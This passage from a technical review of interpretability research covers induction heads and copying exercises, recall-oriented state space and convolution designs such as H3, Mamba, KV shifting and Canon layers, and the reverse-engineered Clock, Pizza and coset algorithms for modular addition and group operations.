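Few-shot accuracy did not consistently improve. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct model and the natural-text model scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other at every size. On 19 function-style tasks, such as capitalising a word or giving the next item in a series, the two models scored similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

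The exercises also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. At the smallest size, perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) was 21.8 for the natural-text model and about 26 for the Bi-Induct models. The gap was smaller at 1 billion parameters, where the scores were 14.1 and 14.9. Training on reversed sequences did not produce heads that copy backwards, so training directly on a pattern does not guarantee that a model will develop the corresponding mechanism.

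### Forming a mechanism and depending on it

A network can contain a working induction head and do equally well without it. Sabry and Belz call a mechanism "load-bearing" if the model's performance depends on it. To test this, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the percentage change in the score on function-style tasks, first for induction heads and then for random ones.

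| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copying | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With backward copying | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With mixed exercises | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text models most at every size. Sabry and Belz take this to mean that natural text leads a model to rely on a few important induction heads, while the exercises lead it to rely on more heads that can replace one another.

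The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If one subtracts the effect of removing random heads, the natural-text model has the largest drop at 0.13 and 1 billion parameters, but not at 0.5 billion, where its drop is 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 for forward copying and 12.5 for the mixed exercises. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its score by 17%, which suggests these measurements are noisy. The test also did not preserve function-vector heads, so removing them may have caused some of the damage.

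A small drop is also hard to interpret, because other heads may take over. In one of the models that Singh and colleagues trained, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head alone could reach 98% accuracy, and so could the others together. The model depended heavily on induction, but not on any particular induction head. If the Bi-Induct models had more spare induction heads, they could depend on induction just as much as the natural-text models and still lose less when a few heads were removed. Removing progressively more induction heads, while leaving function-vector heads in place, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

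However one interprets the ablations, more induction activity did not lead to consistently better few-shot learning at the two smaller sizes. The exercises reward exact copying of meaningless tokens, whereas natural text often rewards combining repetition with grammar and meaning. Sabry and Belz suggest that richer exercises might do better. The prefix-matching score also uses random tokens, so it tests almost exactly what the exercises teach and is a particularly poor measure of success for this kind of training.

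## Induction heads in the design and running of language models

Sabry and Belz got no consistent gain from adding copying exercises to the training text. Other researchers' attempts to build an induction head's abilities into the architecture have had a more visible effect on practice. These attempts began with models meant to run more efficiently than transformers.

### Testing cheaper models for recall

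To generate a token, a transformer compares the current token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A state space model does a fixed amount of work per token. It summarises the text so far in a list of numbers of fixed size, called the state, and updates the state at each position:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input at position i, x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices. In 2022 these models did well on audio and time series but were clearly worse than transformers at language.

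Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for what state space models lacked. They chose two small test tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning. In the induction task, a special token appears once in the middle of a short random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the sequence lists pairs of keys and values, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", and ends with one of the keys. If the last token is "a", the answer is 2.

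The table compares two older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, with a transformer and with H3, the new design from this work. The task scores are for two-layer models. The perplexities (lower is better) are for 12-layer language models with about 125 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
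| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

The tasks separated the weak language models from the strong ones but did not rank them exactly. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but had lower perplexity.

### Inside the H3 layer

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models had trouble recording what came after a particular token and comparing tokens from different parts of a text. H3 supplies the first ability with a shift and the second with multiplication. Like an attention head, it computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It then combines them:

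output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and each SSM is a state space model with a particular kind of matrix A. Suppose the text is the "Aunt Sally" sentence and one part of the layer handles the token "Aunt".

1. The shift moves every key one place along, so the position of "Sally" now holds the key for "Aunt".

2. The layer multiplies the shifted keys by the values. The result is zero unless the previous token was "Aunt", so only the value for "Sally" gets through.

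3. The second state space model, whose matrix A is diagonal, adds this value to its state and keeps it there for the rest of the text.

4. The layer multiplies the output of that state by the query, which is zero unless the current token is "Aunt". When "Aunt" comes up again, the layer outputs "Sally".

The shift in an H3 layer does the job of a previous-token head. In an appendix inspired by Olsson and colleagues, Fu and colleagues sketched how a two-layer transformer can solve associative recall and noted that the first layer's attention approximates a shift matrix. A single H3 layer can therefore do what normally takes two layers of attention. Their hand-written weights give each possible key its own head, which is manageable for the four keys in their example but not for a vocabulary of thousands.

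As a language model, H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer's perplexity. An H3 hybrid with attention in two of its 12 layers beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. But Gated State Spaces, an older design, reached 19.8 with two attention layers. This reduced H3's lead over it from 3.0 points to 0.2, so a little attention could provide most of what H3 had added.

Perfect recall on the test tasks did not bring good few-shot accuracy either. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a pure H3 model with 125 million parameters averaged 43.9% with three examples in the prompt. GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size, averaged 47.2%, and the hybrid averaged 53.7%. Fu and colleagues later trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The practical aim was speed, and a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

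### What Mamba inherited

Tri Dao, one of the two lead authors of the H3 paper, later designed Mamba with Albert Gu. Orgad and colleagues link this state space model to induction heads, partly because of its short convolution, which replaces each token's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and those of the few tokens before it. H3's shift is a similar operation that keeps the most recent inputs and combines them using learned weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) traces Mamba's convolution back to H3's shift.

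Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, studied what the convolution does. They trained small models on a harder version of associative recall, with 32 pairs per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. The best transformers gave the right answer a probability of 100%. Based, a design that alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation, reached 98.9%, and Mamba reached 90.3%. H3 never got above 1.8%, so its near-perfect score in 2022 was a poor guide to how it would do with more to remember.

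To find out how the successful models solved the task, Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key in the sequence with a different token, which made the question unanswerable. They then restored the model's original activity at the input to the second layer, one position at a time. In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. If restoring the activity at "3" brings the answer back, the first layer must have recorded there that "C" came before it, as a previous-token head would. If restoring the activity at the final "C" brings it back, the first layer must have done the whole lookup by itself.

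Transformers and Based showed the first pattern, and Mamba almost always showed the second, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Tests inside the Mamba layer showed that it carries out a kind of induction within one layer, although it had at first appeared not to use induction at all. Mamba learned the task with a convolution window of at least two tokens. It failed with no convolution or with a window of one, which carries nothing over from the previous token. Further interventions showed that the convolution moves information about the key forward and that the state space part then retrieves it. The convolution put this information at the value itself in only one of the trained models.

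Results differ on how necessary the convolution is. When Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) removed it from a one-layer Mamba in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. Both teams searched over learning rates, so the difference may come from the task. Okpekpe and Orvieto asked several questions about each sequence, which gives the model more to learn from, while Arora and colleagues asked one. The task also mattered in Arora and colleagues' own experiments. When keys and values no longer had to be next to each other, Mamba could learn without convolutions by forming a two-layer induction circuit like a transformer's.

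### How far to trust a recall test

*Zoology*, a 2023 paper by Simran Arora and others, introduced multi-query associative recall, the version with several questions. It was meant to be closer to real language and uses a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, compared with about 50 in the standard task. Early results suggested that state space models and other recurrent designs could solve it only if their hidden size was about as large as the sequence length.

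Okpekpe and Orvieto found that much of this failure came from poor tuning. In more than 3,000 training runs, transformers worked across a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba scored near zero at most of them and near 100% in a narrow window. The earlier search had missed that window in some settings. When the search was finer, Mamba solved long sequences with a fairly small hidden size. A designer who rejected an architecture because it failed the recall test might therefore have been misled by a poorly chosen learning rate.

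Okpekpe and Orvieto also ran an experiment similar to the smeared-keys one. A one-layer transformer got 2% of the answers right, and adding a short convolution before its queries, keys and values raised this to 99%. Applying the convolution only to the keys worked just as well. The ordinary one-layer model showed a sudden drop in loss that looked like the formation of induction heads, but its accuracy hardly moved, so such a drop is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it.

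Passing a recall test can also mislead designers. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared transformers with "linear" models, such as Mamba-2, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, were given five sentences stating people's years of birth and then asked for one of the years. With nothing else in the prompt, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text mixed in, transformers stayed at 99.5% or above, while linear models ranged from 72% to 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3%.

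The state of each model had far more room than five names and years require, so lack of space did not cause the problem. A popular test did not reveal it either. The test hides one odd sentence about a "magic number" in a long text, and at 500 tokens every model scored at least 99.4%, because an out-of-place sentence is easier to pick out and keep than an ordinary fact. Fu and colleagues' original tasks, with sequences of 20 or 30 tokens, were easier still.

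Designers still use the induction task. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, tested a design called COFFEE on it. Mamba uses the current token to determine how much of the old state to keep, while COFFEE uses the state itself, an idea the researchers took from control engineering. COFFEE reached near-perfect accuracy with about a hundredth of the parameters and training sequences that Mamba's core component needed. The researchers used the induction task only as a benchmark, and their design did not depend on knowing how a transformer solves it.

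### Shifting keys and values

The most explicit use of the circuit came from the Chinese company Baichuan. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, observed that many researchers had analysed induction heads but few had used the analysis to improve transformers. They looked for a small change that would let a single layer perform induction. Their design blends keys with the previous token's keys, as smeared keys do, and treats values in the same way:

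new K = α_1 K + α_2 Shift(K)

new V = β_1 V + β_2 Shift(V)

Shift moves every entry one position later. Training sets the four numbers separately for each head. If α_2 and β_1 are 1 and the other two are 0, a head matches on the previous token and copies the current one, so it is a complete induction head.

A one-layer model with shifting learned to predict the repeats in sequences of repeated random tokens faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Xu and colleagues then trained full language models with and without shifting. At 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the average score on eight benchmarks was 36.5% without shifting and 38.6% with it. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the scores were 38.1% and 38.8%. They trained most models only once and on private data, so the smaller gain could be noise. But in five pairs of runs with a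 1.5-billion-parameter model, the version with shifting had the lower training loss every time.

It is less clear that better induction caused the improvement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 2.9-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points with five examples in the prompt and 4.0 points with none. An advantage specific to learning from examples should have been larger when the prompt contained them.

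The numbers the model learned also give reason for doubt. Of its 128 sets of keys and values, 102 gave more weight to the same token in both, which does not help with induction. Only 17 had the induction pattern, with keys mostly from the previous token and values mostly from the current one. The random starting values would have put about 32 in that group, so training on balance moved heads out of the induction pattern. A model may need only a few good induction heads, and the shift evidently has other uses in the remaining heads.

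### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu, working at Meta, took the idea further by adding short convolutions throughout the network. The argument for these "Canon layers" is that, in associative recall, an ordinary transformer spends one of its two attention layers on the previous-token step alone. Attention can search an entire text, so using it to reach the token next door is, in Allen-Zhu's comparison, like shooting a bird with a cannon. A Canon layer does this local work directly:

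new h_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_(t−1) + w_2 ⊙ h_(t−2) + w_3 ⊙ h_(t−3)

Here h_t is the list of numbers for the token at position t, and training sets the weights w. Allen-Zhu places these Canon layers before and inside both the attention and the MLP parts of the network. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a hidden size of at least 128. With a Canon layer it needed only 16, the same as a two-layer transformer.

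Canon layers help with more than recall, which Allen-Zhu considers too shallow a task for comparing architectures. One alternative task describes a chain of links between items and asks which item comes several steps after a given one. A standard 12-layer transformer was almost always wrong at four steps, while the same model with Canon layers was right more than half the time at eight. The layers also helped when each link was 10 to 14 tokens long, far more than the convolution can span, so they must do more than pass on the previous token. Perhaps they build a better representation of each item for attention to use.

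These were small models trained on artificial data. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text, the gains were mostly too small to distinguish from random variation. They became clear in a second set of experiments, which used at least a trillion tokens and better data. Allen-Zhu trained 16 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters, half of them with Canon layers, and the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run in every setting. At 8 billion parameters, the MMLU score rose from 60.6% to 62.4%, and the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score with about 30% less training text. The Canon models also used less position encoding, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. An optimised version of the Canon layers added 2–3% to the time per training step.

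Canon layers also changed the ranking of the linear models. Gated DeltaNet corrects what is already in its memory before adding something new, while gated linear attention only adds. At 1.3 billion parameters, Allen-Zhu's improved version of Gated DeltaNet scored 1.1 points higher than gated linear attention on a set of standard benchmarks, but 0.3 points lower when both had Canon layers. Both designs already contained one short convolution, so the Canon layers were adding to existing local mixing. Allen-Zhu suggests that much of the more elaborate memory mechanism had been performing the same function as a convolution.

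### Short convolutions in released models

Several large open models now contain such layers. Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, combines attention with Mamba-2, and Qwen3-Next, released that September, combines it with Gated DeltaNet. Short convolutions are a standard part of both components, so the models' developers did not need any view about induction heads to include them. Allen-Zhu's birth-year results suggest that such hybrids keep some attention partly because they need it to retrieve facts from the text, though the experiments did not test this directly.

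Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines with 975 billion parameters, is a clearer case because its attention layers would work without convolutions. According to vLLM, a software project for running language models, each of Inkling's layers has four short convolutions, each with a window of four tokens. They act on the keys, the values, the attention output and the MLP output. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) explains that the convolutions handle local information so that the rest of the network doesn't have to. Thinking Machines says it chose its departures from the usual transformer design for efficiency and performance on long texts. These are general engineering reasons that do not depend on induction.

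Another open model, the 535-billion-parameter Marin, applies short convolutions to its keys and layer outputs. Allen-Zhu notes that both models appeared after the Canon results became public, but this doesn't show that the results influenced them. Short convolutions are not yet routine in transformers. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, lists them among the features of Inkling that he has seen less often.

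### Would designers have done the same anyway?

Designers could have reached most of these results without looking inside a transformer. The recall tests need only a model's inputs and outputs, and they are older than the work on induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to 2014, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it. Okpekpe and Orvieto credit Olsson and colleagues with introducing the task, which shows how citations can exaggerate a finding's influence. Short convolutions are also older. Primer, a 2021 transformer variant, applied them to queries, keys and values, and KV shifting is close to a special case of that design with a two-token window.

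| Use | What it took from work on induction heads | Role of the internal finding |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | A reason to test recall, and a model for combining a shift with a lookup | Helpful |
| Mamba's short convolution | The shift, by way of H3 | Helpful, but indirectly |
| Multi-query associative recall | A harder form of an existing test | Mostly cited as motivation |
| COFFEE | A benchmark | Not needed |
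| KV shifting | The two-layer circuit itself | Helpful, as the starting point of the design |
| Canon layers | The argument that recall takes two attention layers, and H3's convolution | Somewhat helpful |
| Inkling's convolutions | No specific debt in the reasons given | No clear role |

Olsson and colleagues mainly gave the designers of H3 a reason to take a toy task seriously. State space models fail at plenty of artificial tasks, and without some theory it would have been hard to guess which failures mattered for language. The theory was partly wrong, since induction heads do not explain most few-shot learning. H3 still benefited, because ordinary text is so repetitive that better recall lowers perplexity.

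Knowledge of the circuit was essential only for explaining an existing design. Arora and colleagues had to know that an induction circuit records the key at the value's position before they could look for that record in Mamba. Their interventions then distinguished architectures that solve the same task in different ways, which recall scores could not have done.

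## The algorithm inside a network that learned modular addition

The networks in the modular-addition work are far smaller than any language model. Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm their network learned, which is a bolder claim than the one made about induction heads. Later researchers tested it on the same problem and on related ones.

### Grokking as first reported

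In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables, such as the results of division modulo 97 or of combining two rearrangements of five items. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

The most striking run used half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got almost all of these entries right within 1,000 training steps. It barely generalised to the other half for 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to predict that half almost perfectly. Long delays were typical when the training set was only just large enough. Near that limit, using 1% less of the data for the table of rearrangements increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together. On some tables, the networks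 did not generalise in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed even when trained on 95% of the entries.

Power and colleagues also plotted the weights of the output layer. In a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle, in the order produced by repeatedly adding 8. In a network trained on rearrangements, the weights formed clusters that matched the groupings mathematicians call cosets. Both patterns became important later, but Power and colleagues did not work out how the networks used them.

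### The network and its training

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. It has four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The network trained on 30% of the pairs of a and b for 40,000 epochs and generalised after about 10,000. Weight decay shrank the weights throughout training.

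### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. Turning the hand from zero through the angle for the first number and then through the angle for the second leaves it pointing at their sum modulo 113, because the count starts again from zero after each full turn.

The network does this on several clocks at once, each with its own frequency k. On a clock with frequency k, adding 1 moves the hand by k/113 of a turn, which is an angle of w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

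1. The embedding, which converts each token into a list of numbers, gives the positions of a and b on each clock as cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).

2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the position of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare this position with that of every candidate answer c. The score is 1 if they coincide and lower otherwise:

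cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the scores from all the key frequencies, each with its own weight α, to get the logit for c:

logit(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn, because 14 × 100 leaves a remainder of 44 after division by 113. The number 20 lies at 54/113. These angles add up to 98/113 of a turn, which is where 7 lies, since 14 × 7 = 98.

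One frequency would be enough in principle, because only the right answer scores exactly 1, but a little noise could make a wrong answer score higher. For example, 15 is wrong by 8, but it lies at 97/113 of a turn and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, 15 is almost half a turn from the right answer and scores −0.990. The table shows the scores at the network's five key frequencies, weighted equally.

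| Frequency | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16, and it still scores well below the right one. But logits of 5 and 2.6 would make the right answer only 11 times as likely as that one, and the network's loss on unseen pairs was about 0.00000024, which requires near-certainty. The network therefore also has to make the waves much larger.

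### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found their first clue when they plotted the heads' attention and the neurons' outputs against a and b and saw regular waves. They then used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding had sizeable components at only six, and later parts of the network used five of those.

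They next checked whether the network performed these steps. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Each pattern reads off one combination of the neurons' outputs. If the account is right, these combinations should vary with a and b as cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). Those formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the combinations, and the formula in step 4 explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values cut the loss to about a fifth of its original value.

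Most individual neurons were also simple. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

The ablations gave causal evidence. Removing every frequency except the key ones from the logits lowered the loss by 70%. This is a tiny change in absolute terms because the loss was already close to zero, but it suggests that the 5% of variance outside the formula was mostly noise, since removing a second useful mechanism would have raised the loss. Removing the ten combinations of neuron outputs raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73). Four more networks trained from different random starting points gave similar results, although each had its own three or four key frequencies.

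Step 2 is the least well explained. It requires products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), but most operations in a neural network are weighted sums. Attention can multiply, because a head multiplies what it copies by a share of attention that itself depends on the tokens. Two of the four heads did this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two had opposite patterns of attention and copied nearly the same information, so together they only strengthened the positions of a and b. The MLP layer must therefore have computed the products for the other three frequencies. Nanda and colleagues showed that its neurons matched the right formulas, but did not show how neurons that only add and apply ReLU could do this.

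### The Clock and the Pizza

A small change in design can lead a network to learn a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention and used the algorithm described above, which the paper calls the Clock. The second had all its shares of attention fixed at the same value, so its heads could not multiply. It also learned to answer every question correctly, using a different algorithm called the Pizza.

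The Pizza begins with the same circles but takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into thin slices. The midpoint's direction gives half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. One way uses the approximation

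|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logit for each candidate c is then roughly

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is a weakness because it shrinks to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies helps because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network's embedding to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The Clock network needed only three circles to get them all right.

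After isolating each circle, the researchers compared both formulas with the logits of the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The researchers also measured how much a network's logit for the right answer depends on the difference between a and b. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85, where 0 means that the logit depends only on the difference.

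This second measure is a behavioural test because it uses only logits, and it distinguishes two networks that both always answer correctly. But a researcher with no idea of what happens inside the networks would have had little reason to sort the outputs by a − b.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention ranged from fixed to ordinary. As attention became more variable, the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level of variability. Other networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how those networks add.

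The 34% figure comes from a sample that covered the whole range from fixed to ordinary attention, and the test for a circle was strict, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of ordinary transformers avoid circles. The results are consistent with the 2023 account of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. They correct a broader reading of that account, that any small transformer that learns modular addition will have learned the Clock.

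### From numbers to rearrangements

Two of the five researchers behind the 2023 account soon joined an attempt to extend it to a family of problems based on mathematical groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five items also form a group, but the order in which two rearrangements are combined can change the result.

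Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all such groups. It relies on a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case.

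In a network trained on rearrangements of five items, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Other runs learned different representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks use the same general method but implement it with different circuits, so understanding one network is not enough to understand the others.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but disagreed about the networks' method. They found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied these matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number. More than 99% of the neurons sorted rearrangements at least partly by coset. For example, all the rearrangements that put a particular item in a particular place form one coset.

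A typical neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. The sum is zero if and only if the combined rearrangement puts a particular item in a particular place, such as item 1 in place 5. There are 25 pairings of an item with a place, and knowing which of them hold identifies any rearrangement of five items.

Most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm also fits the coset account, because the number of cosets that two rearrangements share is correlated with the trace. Unlike the matrix account, the coset account also explains why accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell when Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value. In the coset account, each neuron detects whether its two numbers cancel. ReLU outputs zero when they cancel but also when their sum is negative, while the absolute value is zero only when they cancel.

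In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had found real properties of single neurons but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices of a representation permute a small set of points, just as the symmetries of a tetrahedron permute its corners. Each neuron is built from a pair of these points. A neuron's weights fit this pattern exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams reported.

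Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues explained this difference by the number of neurons each representation requires. By their account, a complete circuit for the first needs at least 25 neurons, and one for the second needs at least 100.

They also tested the explanations more strictly than before, using what they call compact proofs, in which a program uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network faster than by trying every input. An explanation that misses something important usually gives a weak guarantee. For 45 of 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five items, the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time a full check took. The coset account never guaranteed more than 0%.

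That zero does not refute the coset account, because the researchers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof. A more worrying result came when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe. The effects were in the same direction, so the interventions had given the account weaker support than they seemed to. The new account is also incomplete, because it describes only about half of the networks.

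The correction from this dispute applies to the attempt to generalise the 2023 result and doesn't affect the explanation of the original network. Because 113 is prime, the only cosets in addition modulo 113 are single numbers and the whole set, so a neuron in that network could not sort numbers into useful exact cosets.

### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, loosened the idea of a coset so that it also covers prime numbers. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For instance, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10, respectively.

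If the modulus is not prime, a neuron with a suitable frequency can respond only to numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by one of the modulus's factors. If the modulus is prime, the neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and the answer is the number that the sets have in common. In the example above, frequency 14 hardly separates 7 from 15, but frequency 35 does.

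The researchers tested the idea on Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs, with one to four layers and many different moduli. Almost all neurons in the first layer followed simple waves. In the MLPs, the researchers could replace the neurons in every layer with sums of such waves and keep 100% accuracy. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

The theory also helps explain why the 2023 network needed so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments agreed. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer ahead of all others by 10% of its score. But they could not explain why networks with fixed input codes and a single hidden layer use every available frequency,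 while those with a trainable embedding or another layer use only a handful.

McCracken and colleagues extend the 2023 result by describing what several kinds of network have in common. They compare this shared description to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a set of linked points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The description omits how a network multiplies, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ, so whether they count as the same algorithm depends on the level of detail.

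*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) takes a similar position. It hypothesizes that all these networks approximate the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum, but differ in the intermediate steps. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. But they tested only modular addition. For rearrangements, they relied on the coset account, which Wu and colleagues had already found incomplete.

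### How neurons multiply together

None of this explained how ReLU neurons produce the products in step 2. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the Pizza network's MLP layer doubles angles, but only by listing its outputs for every possible input, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) pointed out. That paper explained the layer as a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons act like sample points whose sum approximates a smooth curve.

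*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account of how the neurons combine. It used a simpler network with 512 ReLU neurons, no attention and a modulus of 23. Each neuron had one frequency w and its own starting angle, or phase, φ. For inputs x and y, the neuron received cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ). It contributed to the logit of each candidate j in proportion to cos(wj + 2φ), so its output phase was always twice its input phase.

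The algebra is easiest if the neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. A neuron's contribution to the logit of j is then proportional to

cos²(w(x−y)/2) × [ cos(w(x+y−j)) + 2cos(wj+2φ) + cos(w(x+y+j)+4φ) ]

The first term in the brackets is the Clock's score, which is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The other two terms are noise that depends on φ. In the trained network, the phases within each frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so the noise cancelled when the network added the neurons' contributions. The group therefore performed the multiplication accurately, although no single neuron did. He et al. call this majority voting.

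The factor in front of the brackets is a slightly different form of the Pizza algorithm's weakness. It leaves false peaks at 2x and 2y even when the network uses every frequency, as He and colleagues proved. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer is 14 and the false peaks are at 10 and 18. The false peaks are half as high as the true one, so the network still gives the right answer with near-certainty once its weights are large enough.

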